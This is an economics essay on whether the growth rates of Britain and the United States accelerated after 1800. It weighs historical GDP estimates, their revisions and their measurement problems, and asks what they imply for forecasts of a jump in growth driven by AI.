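# Growth-Rate Acceleration in Britain and the United States since 1800, and What It Implies for the Size of a Future Growth Jump

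## The question, and how growth is measured

Economists usually define economic growth as the yearly percentage increase in a country's output per person, adjusted for inflation. For most of history it was close to zero even in the richest places. It was a fraction of a percent a year in Britain around 1800, and about two percent in the United States for most of the twentieth century. After that it stopped rising, and then it slowed. People who try to forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) care a good deal about whether growth could jump again, and by how much, and much of their argument depends on how to read this record.

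In an online exchange in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked what technology could make world output double in under eight years, leaving aside artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do more or less any intellectual work a person can). That takes growth of slightly over 9% a year, roughly three times the world's recent pace. He considered cheap solar or fusion power, asteroid mining, self-driving cars, 3D printing and narrower kinds of AI, among others, and none seemed big enough. His reason was that, on a quick look, American growth rates had hardly changed in 200 years, even though energy and materials had become far cheaper and many new technologies had arrived. World growth was last below half its present rate in 1875 (ignoring the Great Depression), when the world was very different, so another doubling of the growth rate looked like "a pretty tall order".

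Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Kokotajlo was underestimating how much growth had risen, and so overestimating how much new technology a further rise would take. He used British figures instead of American ones because settlers in America were still taking new land around 1800. British output per person grew 0.4% a year from 1800 to 1850, 1.0% from 1850 to 1900, 0.8% from 1900 to 1950 and 2.4% from 1950 to 2000. He also objected to the end date, because growth rose until about the middle of the twentieth century and then stalled. Comparing 1800 with 2020 therefore counts seventy years of later technology, including jets, computers and the internet, as if the earlier rise had required it. Comparing 1800 with 1950 shows a larger rise in growth with a smaller change in technology.

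Christiano named the weak spot himself: the first half of the twentieth century was a rough time for Britain, and some of the growth after 1950 may have been catch-up. That is a real worry, since the step from 0.8% to 2.4% is the largest in his series. (France, which he also checked, shows much the same shape, from 0.7% to 1.2%, 1.2% again, and then 2.8%, but France had the same wars.)

Kokotajlo accepted the figures, and the disagreement shifted to why growth had risen. If it rose because many things improved across every sector, more improvement of that kind might raise it again. If it rose mainly because of a few drivers, such as engines and electricity, a forecaster should be able to name their successors. Software was the obvious candidate, and Kokotajlo wondered why it had not raised growth already.

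### The argument from precedent

Christiano's reply relies on four premises:

1. Growth in the leading economies rose several-fold between 1800 and the mid-twentieth century.
2. New technology caused the rise, and one can gauge roughly how much technology it took.
3. The right way to measure the rise is as a ratio, so that what matters is how many times faster growth became.
4. What raised growth before can do so again.

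Someone could accept all the British figures and still reject the conclusion, because the figures bear only on the claim that growth rose. The conclusion also depends on measuring that rise as a ratio. An increase from 0.4% to 2.4% is both a sixfold rise and a rise of two percentage points. Multiplying today's 2% by six gives 12%, well past Kokotajlo's threshold, while adding two points gives only 4%, far below it.

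Economists use much the same argument today. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a standard model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. Without AI, growth in output per person gradually falls to 1.8% a year by 2100. If AI turns out like earlier information technology, growth settles at around 2.1%. If it turns out like an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1%, more than double the baseline, which Ye and colleagues describe as consistent with past industrial revolutions. The choice of precedent also affects projected warming. Under weak climate policy, AI adds 0.8°C by 2100 in the industrial-revolution case, instead of 0.1°C.

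### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds, so a quantity that grows g percent a year is (1 + g/100)^t times as large after t years and doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g/100) years. For small rates, the doubling time is about 70/g years.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Size after 50 years (start = 1) | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 174 years | 1.2 | British output per person, 1800–1850 |
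| 1% | 70 years | 1.6 | British output per person, 1850–1900 |
| 2% | 35 years | 2.7 | American output per person since 1870 |
| 9% | 8 years | 74 | Kokotajlo's threshold, total world output |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 500,000 | "Explosive growth", total world output |

The 30% figure is the threshold for explosive growth used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021). The rule of 70 starts to become inaccurate at rates that high (it would give a doubling time of 2.3 years).

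Doubling times also show why many people find it natural to compare growth rates by their ratio. Doubling a low growth rate roughly halves the doubling time, whatever the starting rate. The effect of adding one percentage point depends on the starting rate. It cuts the doubling time from 70 years to 35 if growth was 1%, but only from 8 years to a little over 7 if growth was 9%. This does not settle which measure is right for forecasting, since the causes of growth might add to one another instead of multiplying.

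### Total output, output per person and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. A loaf of bread is a final good, but the flour the baker used is not counted separately because the price of the loaf already includes it. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) defines GDP per person as GDP divided by the population. "Real" GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation.

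Total output grows at roughly the growth rate of output per person plus that of population, so growth in total output and growth in output per person can change by different amounts. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) gives figures for Western Europe and the United States combined. From 1820 to 1900, output per person grew 1.24% a year and population 1.01%, or about 2.3% for total output. From 1900 to 2006, the rates were 1.94% and 0.76%, or about 2.7% for total output. The growth rate of output per person therefore rose by more than half, while that of total output rose by about a fifth. Kokotajlo's 9% refers to total output and Christiano's British rates are per person, so a comparison between them has to allow for population growth.

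Neither of these quantities measures technology. For that, economists mostly use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all the measured inputs together. The equation is usually written as output = TFP × K^α × H^(1−α), where K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, H is labour adjusted for skill, and α is a number between zero and one that sets capital's weight. Economists have data for everything in the equation except TFP, so they solve for it. This procedure, called growth accounting, makes TFP a residual. It includes new knowledge, anything else that lets the same inputs produce more, such as a better allocation of workers among firms, and any error in the data. In 1956 the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance".

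Jones finds that output per hour in American private business grew 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013. TFP accounts for 2.0 points of that, a more skilled workforce for 0.3, and capital for only 0.1. Capital looks so unimportant partly because, when better technology makes it worthwhile to build more machines, Jones credits those machines to TFP. The older convention credits them to capital, which would reduce his 2.0 points to about 1.3 with α at the customary one third. TFP figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable, even for the same country and years.

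The argument from precedent needs growth figures from a frontier economy, the large economy with the most productive techniques of its day. A country well behind the leaders can grow very fast by adopting techniques developed elsewhere. By Christiano's figures, Chinese output per person did not grow on average between 1800 and 1950, then grew 6.9% a year from 2000 to 2016. Such growth is little evidence of what inventions do for an economy that has nobody to copy. Jones follows the common practice of using the United States to represent the frontier over the last century or so. *Is US Economic Growth Over?* (2012), by the American growth economist Gordon, uses Britain until 1906 and the United States after that. The 1906 date is open to dispute, since the two countries were already level in 1880 in the Maddison Project's database, the main international collection of long-run GDP estimates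 and the source for Our World in Data.

### Output before official statistics

Governments in western Europe and North America began to publish regular national accounts only during or shortly after the Second World War, so figures for earlier years are reconstructions. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (2021), sorts estimates into four kinds: official estimates; historical estimates that use similar methods and a similar range of data; historical estimates based on proxies such as wages and the urban share of the population; and "guesstimates". Britain is among the best-documented cases, and historians can build up its GDP sector by sector from the output of farms, workshops and offices.

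The work is painstaking and relies on a fair number of assumptions. In *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) took crop yields from surviving farm accounts and from probate inventories, which list a dead farmer's possessions. They multiplied yields by acreage to estimate crop output, and estimated livestock output in a similar way from numbers of animals. They had no direct measure of domestic and personal services, so they assumed that output grew in line with population, which rules out any growth per person in that sector.

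Industry shows how much the weighting can matter. The available series cover only 56% of British industrial output, and they include cotton and iron, which grew much faster than the rest. An older index by Walther Hoffmann scaled up every series to fill the gap, which in effect doubled the weight of cotton and iron and overstated industrial growth during the Industrial Revolution. Later historians scaled up only the other industries. The revised series of Broadberry and van Leeuwen broadly agrees with its immediate predecessor on the long-run path of output but gives different growth rates for shorter periods. This matters because the argument from precedent uses half-century rates.

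How much could errors of this kind matter? Broadberry describes a grading scheme in which a "good" estimate has a margin of error of between 5% and 15%, with 10% as the average. Suppose the estimate of British output per person in 1800 was off by 10% and the one for 1850 was exactly right. Spread over fifty years, the error comes to about 0.19 percentage points a year. The true rate for 1800–1850 could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the rise to 2.4% anywhere from fourfold to more than elevenfold. In percentage points the same uncertainty hardly shows, since the rise would be between 1.8 and 2.2 points. Slow early growth is the denominator of the ratio, and it is also the number that historians know least well. (An error that affected both dates equally would cancel out, so this is something of a bad case.)

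The twentieth-century figures have problems too. The Maddison Project adjusted the British series for 1908–1950 to fit a separate comparison that put American output per person 26% above Britain's in 1907–09. According to Our World in Data, it chose to adjust the British series partly because two wartime inflations had left doubts about British price data. The adjusted years make up most of the half-century for which Christiano found growth of 0.8%.

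### Goods that did not exist before

Comparing output across time requires removing the effect of price changes, which is difficult when the goods themselves change. Televisions, for example, had no price in 1800. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) avoided this problem for artificial light by pricing the light itself instead of the candles, lamps or bulbs. He found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, an error of more than 3% a year. Light is an extreme case and a small part of anyone's budget, but the problem is general. Nordhaus points out that most of what people consume today includes items that nobody produced in 1800.

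Official indexes tend to miss much of the gain from a new product. They place no value on its becoming available, and, as Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) explain in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, they often add it only years later, after the steepest early price falls and the first improvements in quality. Bresnahan and Gordon ask whether you would rather spend a thousand dollars from the Sears mail-order catalogue of 1893 or from that of 1993. By the official index, prices rose more than tenfold in between, so the money should buy far more from the old catalogue. But the old catalogue has no video recorders, and steak is no substitute for someone who wants one. They guess that most people would say the cost of living rose by a factor of three, five or seven. If five is right and the official figure is ten, the official record understates growth by about 0.7 percentage points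 a year over the century. That estimate rests on a guess about what people would choose, not on a survey, but it is large next to growth rates of one or two percent.

Some of today's gap is easier to quantify. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* (2026) treats free content, from advertising-funded broadcasts to AI services, as something users obtain by barter. This raises American GDP growth by 0.04 percentage points a year for 1929–1995, 0.09 for 1995–2022 and 0.22 for 2022–2025. The correction is growing but is still too small to reverse the recent slowdown.

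The argument from precedent depends less on the size of the undercount than on whether it changed. If official figures missed 0.7 percentage points of growth a year in every period, Christiano's 0.4% and 2.4% become 1.1% and 3.1%. The rise is then less than threefold instead of sixfold, although the difference is still two points. If the figures missed nothing before 1850 and 0.7 points a year after 1950, growth rose nearly eightfold, from 0.4% to 3.1%.

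## Britain's growth rate from 1800 to 2000

Measured over shorter periods, Britain's growth rate looks more like a long plateau with a rise at each end than like the climb with one dip in Christiano's half-century averages. The rates below come from Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022), which combines estimates by Broadberry and four co-authors for the years before 1870 with Bank of England and official figures for the years since.

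| Period | Total output (% a year) | Population (% a year) | Output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750s–1800s | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1800s–1850s | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1850s–1870 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1973–2000 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The early rows give growth between decade averages, so "1800s–1850s" means roughly 1805 to 1855. The row for 1913–1950 is an average of three shorter periods, and the last row combines Broadberry's rate for 1973–1995 with his rate for 1995–2007, applied to the last five years. He gives total output growth between the 1850s and 1870 as 0.12%, evidently a misprint for 2.12%, which is the sum of the other two columns. The 0.6% per person in the same row also looks too low, because elsewhere in the same work he puts growth per person at 1.1% a year between the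 1830s and the 1860s.

Growth in total output rose much less than growth in output per person. Total output grew an average of 2.1% a year from the 1800s to the 1850s and about 2.5% from 1950 to 2000, a rise of less than a fifth, while growth per person nearly tripled, from 0.7% to 2.1%. The difference arises because population growth slowed from 1.3% a year in the earlier period to 0.3% in the later one. This is only arithmetic, since extra people also produce things and total output would have grown more slowly without them. Kokotajlo's question was about total output, so the British rise relevant to it is much smaller than the rise in growth per person.

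Output per person had grown faster than 0.7% a year in earlier periods, at 0.76% in the half-century after the Black Death and 0.82% in the second half of the seventeenth century. But population was falling in both periods, which left more land and equipment for each survivor, and no country can sustain growth that way. After 1800 Britain grew at a similar rate per person while its population rose faster than in any earlier period since 1270. Broadberry thinks the Industrial Revolution had more to do with the economy shrinking less often than with it growing faster.

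### How the estimates of early growth came down

Estimates of Britain's growth in the early 1800s have changed a lot over the past forty years. The older standard figures, which Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962, showed growth taking off quickly after 1800. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares estimates from the early 1980s, which relied on Deane and Cole for the first decades, with estimates from the Bank of England's current dataset.

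| Period | Total output, early-1980s estimate (% a year) | Total output, current estimate (% a year) | Output per worker or hour, early-1980s estimate (% a year) | Output per hour, current estimate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
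| 1924–1937 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

(The older estimates for 1830–1856 actually cover 1831–1860, and before 1856 they measure output per worker, not per hour.)

The biggest revision is for 1800–1830, where estimated growth in total output fell from 2.7% to 1.6% a year. Deane and Cole had started from money incomes in benchmark years and, according to Nicholas Crafts, adjusted for inflation with an inappropriate price index. Crafts and Knick Harley, whose revised figures became standard in 1992, also corrected older industrial indexes that gave too much weight to cotton and iron.

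The weights in an index of industrial output affect its measured growth rate. Suppose cotton output grows 6% a year and the rest of industry grows 1%. If cotton is a tenth of industry, industrial output grows 1.5% a year. If the index mistakenly doubles cotton's weight, it shows growth of 2%. The correct weight also changed over time, because mechanisation made cloth cheaper. An index that uses early prices therefore values each extra yard of cloth too highly.

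Broadberry and van Leeuwen produced the first annual series for 1700–1870 in 2010, and within five years a larger team had extended it back to 1270. To weight the sectors, the team started with an input-output table for 1841, which records what industries bought from and sold to one another. They calculated earlier weights from output and prices, and changed the weights about every fifty years. In their series, industry grew 3.0% a year between 1801 and 1851, services 2.2% and agriculture 0.7%. Because industry made up only about a third of the economy, total growth was lower than industry's, at 2.1%.

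Services were a slightly larger share of output than industry in 1801, and the evidence for them is less direct. The team estimated freight from the tonnage of merchant ships and the distances they sailed, and finance from the amount of money in circulation compared with national income. They used the exchequer's accounts for government and inferred domestic trade from the share of farm and factory output that reached a market. These methods are sensible, but a good part of estimated output before 1870 therefore rests on proxies.

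Pereira (2010) tested the output of individual industries for changes in trend and found that growth accelerated in most of them during the Industrial Revolution, not only in cotton and iron. Growth in the whole economy could still be slow because these industries began small and much of the workforce was employed elsewhere.

The main alternative to the output method is to add up incomes. The economic historian Gregory Clark combines wages, rents and the earnings of capital, and in his series people at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no richer than their ancestors 400 years earlier. Broadberry considers this series unreliable because it assumes that people worked the same number of days each year, when the evidence points to a long rise in days worked. If people did work more days, yearly income could grow while daily wages stood still. The two sides disagree less about what came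 next. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark finds that efficiency growth in the English economy rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within fifty years of 1800.

These revisions make a great difference to the argument from precedent. Population grew about 1.3% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century. Subtracting that from total growth in 1800–1830 leaves annual growth per person of 1.4% on the early-1980s estimate, 0.6% on Crafts and Harley's estimate of about 1.9% total growth, and 0.3% on the current estimate. Growth per person in 1950–2000 was 2.1% a year, so the rate rose by half on the first estimate, nearly fourfold on the second and more than sevenfold on the third. In percentage points, the rise is 0.7, 1.5 and 1.8. The last revision lowered the early rate by only 0.3 points but doubled the ratio of the later rate to the early one.

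### Revisions at the other end

The post-war figures have also been revised, but upward. The current official accounts put growth in total output at 3.4% a year in 1950–1973, compared with 2.8% in the older ones. Crafts attributes about 0.3 percentage points of the increase to a change in the price index used to remove inflation from spending, and about 0.15 points to a new convention that counts research and development as investment.

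Broadberry does not accept the new figures for comparisons between countries. British statisticians at the time estimated GDP from spending, incomes and output. The output estimates rested largely on physical quantities and producers' prices, so a new consumer price index gives no reason to change them. Raising only the spending estimate would make it disagree with the others, and that discrepancy would need explaining. Historians have also compared British productivity directly with American and German productivity at many dates, and those comparisons can be used to check the growth rates in between. These seem good reasons to be wary of the higher figure, though they do not show that the old price index was right.

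The choice of figures changes Christiano's result. British output per person grew about 2.4% a year from 1950 to 2000 in the current official figures, which matches his rate, but 2.1% in the figures Broadberry prefers. Christiano's early rate of 0.4% is also lower than Broadberry's 0.7%. Some of that gap comes from the dates. In the Maddison Project's 2020 release, growth is 0.5% a year between the single years 1800 and 1850 and 1.5% from 1850 to 1870, so an average that ends a few years after 1850 is higher. Growth rose a little less than threefold using Broadberry's rates for both periods, compared with sixfold using Christiano's.

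Ireland is a smaller complication. MeasuringWorth's *What Was the U.K. GDP Then?* gives British GDP both for the country's present borders and for the United Kingdom as it was at the time, which included all of Ireland from 1801. Ireland had more than 30% of the United Kingdom's population before the famine of the 1840s and less than 10% by 1920, and it was substantially poorer than the rest. If the average Irish person had always produced half as much as the average Briton, the fall in Ireland's share would have added about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth in GDP per person between 1846 and 1920, even with no growth in either place. Broadberry's figures avoid this problem because they leave out southern Ireland.

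### A step or a gradual rise

A rise in the growth rate is easier to link to the technology in use at the time if it happened in a particular decade than if it was spread over a century. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, tested which of these happened in Britain using the annual estimates of Broadberry and his co-authors, after extending them to 1913. They used the logarithm of output per person, which shows steady growth as a straight line and a lasting change in the growth rate as a bend. Their preferred line has a one-off jump in level at the Black Death and bends in 1663, 1707 and 1822.

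| Period | Trend growth of output per person (% a year) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03 | 0.00–0.06 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 0.68–1.00 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 0.21–0.33 |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03 | 0.97–1.09 |

On this account, growth rose around 1822 from 0.27% to 1.03%, an almost fourfold increase of about three quarters of a percentage point. The average for 1800–1850, with 22 years at the lower rate and 28 at the higher, is 0.70%. That is very close to Broadberry's figure, but the economy was not growing at that rate in either 1800 or 1850.

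The dates are less certain than the narrow intervals suggest. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, guided by the existing historical account. Computer methods for finding breaks tend to assume that a good or bad year has no effect on the next one, which is clearly false here. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the dates and the underlying data. An earlier analysis by Greasley and colleagues, which ran to 2011 and allowed exactly two breaks, put them in 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills call that analysis superficial, and it was a side issue in its paper. Still, if the break came in 1853, Britain had another thirty years of new technology, including most of its early railways, before growth picked up.

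For total output, a gradual rise in growth fits better than a step. A trend made of straight lines breaks in 1781, when growth goes from 0.60% to 2.04% a year. Crafts and Mills get a better fit by letting the trend curve after 1781, so that growth rises slowly to a peak of 2.27% in 1857 and then declines. Growth in industrial output follows a similar path, peaking at 2.99% in 1842. For output per person, allowing a curve did not improve the fit, so there is no reason to replace the step with a gradual rise.

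A smooth curve fitted to the data, without choosing in advance where it bends, shows growth per person climbing to about 1.25% a year in the middle of the nineteenth century and then falling back. However, the standard errors are around 0.8 percentage points, so the curve cannot show that growth differed between any two periods. The data probably can't distinguish a step in 1822 from a rise spread over a few decades. In either case, most of the nineteenth century's acceleration had happened by about 1860.

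Output per hour kept accelerating for somewhat longer. In the current estimates Crafts uses, it grew 0.3% a year in 1800–1830, 1.1% in 1830–1856 and 2.1% in 1856–1873, then slowed to 1.1% before the First World War. The 1856–1873 rate was about the same as the rate between 1973 and 2007. It was high partly because total hours worked hardly grew, which also meant that output per person rose less than output per hour. Crafts warns that historical estimates of hours are not very reliable, so I would put less weight on the exact peak than on the slowdown after it.

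### Which growth rate counts as 1950's

Christiano's case rests on comparing 1800 with 1950. But a growth rate describes a stretch of years, and 1950 lies on the border between a slow stretch and the fastest one in British history. His own averages are 0.8% for the fifty years before it and 2.4% for the fifty years after. Measured from 0.4%, growth had doubled by 1950 if one looks back, and risen sixfold if one looks forward. (His graph looks forward: each point averages growth over at least the next thirty years.)

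Broadberry's figures require the same choice, as well as the choice of a starting rate. The table compares several possible later rates with two starting rates, the average for the 1800s–1850s and the trend that Crafts and Mills find before 1822.

| Years used for the later rate | Growth per person (% a year) | Multiple of 0.74% (1800s–1850s) | Multiple of 0.27% (trend, 1707–1822) |
|---|---|---|---|
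| 1913–1950 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 1929–1950 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 1913–2000 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 1950–2000 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 8.9 |

The measured increase in Britain's growth rate therefore ranges from a fifth to ninefold. Using percentage points does not help much, since the increase still ranges from 0.1 to 2.1 points.

Using the growth rate after 1950 weakens Christiano's argument. He chose 1950 as the end date because the comparison then pairs a larger rise in growth with a smaller change in technology. But if the growth rate comes from 1950–2000, the comparison must also include the technology that firms adopted in those years. This would be less of a problem if much of the post-war boom came from the spread of things that already existed in 1950, such as cars and electrical machinery. That may be true, but showing it requires evidence about technology, which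 growth figures don't provide.

Looking back has the opposite problem, because the years before 1950 were unusual. In Broadberry's figures, output per person grew only 0.2% a year from 1913 to 1929, then 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1938 and again from 1938 to 1950. Output per person rose during each world war and slumped afterwards, and the slump after the first was catastrophic. The Great Depression was fairly mild in Britain. Leaving out 1913–1929 therefore raises the pre-1950 rate from 0.9% to 1.4%. But this adjustment is generous, because it removes the collapse while keeping any recovery from it.

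A longer average is fairer because it includes both the slow years and the recovery from them. Growth per person averaged about 1.5% a year from 1913 to 1973, and about 1.6% from 1913 to 2000. That is clearly faster than the nineteenth century's 1.0%, but only by about half.

The data for these decades are also uncertain. The Maddison Project adjusted the British series for 1908–1950 but not the American one, partly because of doubts about wartime prices and partly because Britain was the productivity leader in the nineteenth century and is the reference point for most historical comparisons (Our World in Data, 2025). The revised figures put British output per person in 1913 about 5% higher, relative to 1973, than Maddison's older ones did. If the whole revision falls between 1913 and 1950, it lowers growth in those years by about 0.12 percentage points a year. That is too little to hide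 an acceleration, but it is as large as the difference in growth between 1913–1950 and the 1800s–1850s.

The British record fits two separate rises better than one long acceleration from 1800 to 1950. Growth per person rose from about 0.3% to 1.0% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, stayed near or below that average for about a century, and then rose to about 2.1% after 1950. The earlier rise was larger as a ratio (nearly fourfold against twofold), but the later one was larger in percentage points (1.1 against 0.8). Only the earlier rise happened while Britain was the frontier economy. By 1950 the average American worker produced 67% more than the average British worker, so Britain had much to copy from the United States.

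## The American growth rate, and the two records joined

The United States overtook Britain well before 1950, so its record is the better guide to frontier growth in the twentieth century. The record goes back to 1790, though its early figures are less reliable than Britain's. The economists Louis Johnston and Samuel Williamson produced the standard annual series. According to MeasuringWorth's *What Was the U.S. GDP Then?*, it links the economists' own estimates for 1790–1928 to official figures from 1929 onwards. The rates below come from the 2007 version.

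| Period | Total output (% a year) | Population (% a year) | Output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 3.88 | 3.00 | 0.85 |
| 1850–1900 | 4.39 | 2.40 | 1.94 |
| 1900–1950 | 3.16 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| 1950–2000 | 3.48 | 1.26 | 2.19 |

Kokotajlo's quick look was right about total output, which grew slightly faster in the first of these half-centuries than in the last. But in the early nineteenth century most of that growth came from population, which was growing fast enough to double every 23 years. By the late twentieth century, population growth had fallen by more than half, while the growth rate of output per person had risen 2.6-fold. The slower population growth offset that rise in the growth rate of total output.

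Christiano replied by switching to Britain, but he could have kept the American figures and divided by population. In Broadberry's figures, British growth per person rose 2.8-fold between the same two half-centuries, so the rise was fairly similar in size in the two countries. It came earlier in the United States, where four fifths of the increase had happened by 1850–1900, while most of Britain's came after 1950.

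Population still matters to Kokotajlo's question. If the American population grew 3% a year today and output per person grew 2.2%, total output would grow about 5.3% a year and double in 13 or 14 years. That is well short of his 9%, even if we generously assume that the extra people would be as productive as everyone else.

### Competing estimates for 1800–1860

Williamson writes in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928* that nobody defined GDP or collected data on it before the 1930s. He and Johnston therefore started from benchmark years, roughly one per decade, for which other historians had estimated output. They took the benchmarks for 1799–1829 from Thomas Weiss and based those for 1839–1909 on Robert Gallman's work. For the years in between, they used an annual index of industrial production and assumed that farm output and housing grew at a constant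 rate from one benchmark to the next.

Williamson advises against using the result for sophisticated time-series analysis, which rules out the kind of trend-break test that Crafts and Mills ran on British data. Half-century averages are safer because 1800, 1850 and 1900 each fall one year after a benchmark year.

The benchmarks before 1839 are themselves partly conjecture. Historians have too little direct evidence on output in those years, so they estimate output per person from its parts:

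output per person = share of people who work × (farm share of workers × output per farm worker + non-farm share × output per non-farm worker)

The growth estimate then depends heavily on how many people worked on farms. Suppose a non-farm worker produced twice as much as a farm worker. If the farm share of workers fell from 75% to 55% over fifty years, that alone would raise output per worker by 16%, or 0.3% a year. Total growth per person was below 1% a year, so an error in the farm share could change the estimate substantially. *Economic Growth Before 1860* (Weiss, 1989) found slower growth and a more gradual acceleration than the older series by the economic historian Paul David. *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860* (Weiss, 1992) returned to the labour-force figures.

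The estimated growth rate also depends on how output is defined. Johnston and Williamson use Weiss's narrow definition of GDP. A broader one also counts what families made for themselves at home and the work of turning land into farms. When a family began buying cloth instead of weaving it, the narrow measure counted the whole purchase as new output, while the broad measure also subtracted the weaving that had stopped. The narrow measure therefore probably overstates growth in this period.

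| Estimate | Years | Output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Williamson, on Weiss's benchmarks | 1799–1829 | 0.6 |
| Johnston and Williamson, from Weiss's last benchmark to Gallman's first | 1829–1839 | 1.5 |
| Johnston and Williamson, on Gallman's benchmarks | 1839–1859 | 1.7 |
| Johnston and Williamson, whole period | 1800–1860 | 1.0 |
| Maddison Project, 2020 release | 1800–1850 | 0.7 |
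| Maddison Project, 2020 release | 1850–1870 | 1.4 |

The estimates switch from Weiss to Gallman in the 1830s, in the middle of the acceleration. If Gallman's method simply gave higher output than Weiss's, the 1830s would show growth that never happened. But a mismatch in level can't explain why growth was also much faster within the Gallman years than within the Weiss years. The acceleration is still not certain, since calculations based on hours worked show a very stable trend between 1800–1835 and 1835–1855.

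The economic historians Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimate American income by adding up what people earned. Their 2016 Naked Capitalism column, *Unequal Gains*, describes larger swings. The War of Independence and its aftermath may have cut American income per person by as much as 30% between 1774 and 1790. By 1860 Americans had regained a lead over Britain of as much as 46%. If the two countries had been level in 1800, a lead of that size would mean that American income per person grew about 0.6 percentage points a year faster than Britain's, or nearly 1.4% a year, well above Johnston and Williamson's 1.0%.

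The size of the wartime loss affects how much of the later growth counts as recovery. In Johnston and Williamson's series, output per person rose 35% between 1790 and 1800. Undoing a 30% fall takes a 43% rise. If the 30% and 35% figures are both right, most of the recovery was over by 1800, and the rest added only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next half-century.

The American lead that Lindert and Williamson estimate is very hard to reconcile with the Maddison Project's figures, which put American output per person 16% below Britain's in 1850 and 18% below it in 1870. The Maddison Project's notes, as Our World in Data reproduces them, describe 1880, the project's date for parity, as close to Lindert and Williamson's results, though a 46% American lead twenty years earlier does not look close. Different price data may explain part of the gap, because comparing two countries'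 incomes requires a set of relative prices.

### Did new land inflate early American growth?

Christiano set the American figures aside because settlers around 1800 were still taking new land, much of it from Native Americans. He said he didn't know much about the subject and might be completely wrong. His conjecture seems right for total output and mostly wrong for output per person.

New land gave a population growing 3% a year somewhere to farm. The Maddison Project's notes describe American growth until about 1870 as partly extensive, from newly settled territory, and partly intensive, from east coast cities and industry. Extensive growth adds people and output together, so it can raise total output for decades without making the average person richer.

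For output per person, what counts is the amount of land each person has to work with. If landowners receive a share β of national income, then under the usual assumptions of growth accounting:

land's contribution to growth per person = β × (growth rate of land − growth rate of population)

For illustration, assume that β is 0.15. If American farmland grew 3% a year, as fast as the population, land had no net effect on growth per person. If farmland had not grown at all, crowding would have cut growth per person by 0.45 percentage points a year, from 0.85% to 0.4%. New land therefore made a real difference by preventing a loss. Land could raise growth per person above what technology and investment could deliver only if it grew faster than population or improved in quality.

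Britain could not add much farmland, and its population grew about 1.3% a year. On the same assumption, and ignoring imported food, crowding lowered its annual growth per person by about 0.2 percentage points. Without that loss, Broadberry's rate for 1800–1850 would have been a little over 0.9%, close to the American 0.85%. Nothing here suggests that land made American growth per person unusually fast for its time.

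Settlement may even have lowered average output per person. Lindert and Williamson (2016), in *American colonial incomes, 1650–1774*, list the frontier among the reasons why colonial income per person grew so slowly, because incomes were lower there than on the coast and the population grew much faster. Suppose output per person is 100 on the coast and 70 on the frontier, and the frontier's share of the population rises from 10% to 40% over fifty years. The average falls from 97 to 88, which takes about 0.2 percentage points a year off growth, even though output per person hasn't changed in either region. Their evidence stops in 1774, however, and some land that settlers took later, such as new cotton land in the South, may have been more productive than the land they left.

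The figures also leave out most Native Americans. When settlers took land, their harvests entered the statistics as new output, and nobody subtracted what the previous occupants had produced on it. If the missing people numbered a tenth of the recorded population in 1800, produced half as much each, and had become a negligible share by 1850, counting them would lower growth in total output over that period by about 0.1 percentage points a year. It would raise growth per person by about the same amount, because it would lower average output per person in 1800. GDP does not measure the harm done to Native Americans.

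If land had inflated growth per person around 1800, the true acceleration since then would be larger than the table shows. That would help Christiano's case, though his case barely depends on this adjustment.

### Two percent a year since 1870

In *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, Halperin writes that American output per person has grown "a shockingly steady 2% per year for the last 150 years" and calls this the most important fact in modern macroeconomics. The growth rate stayed the same even as running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web arrived. Davidson likewise treats growth per person at the frontier as constant for 150 years.

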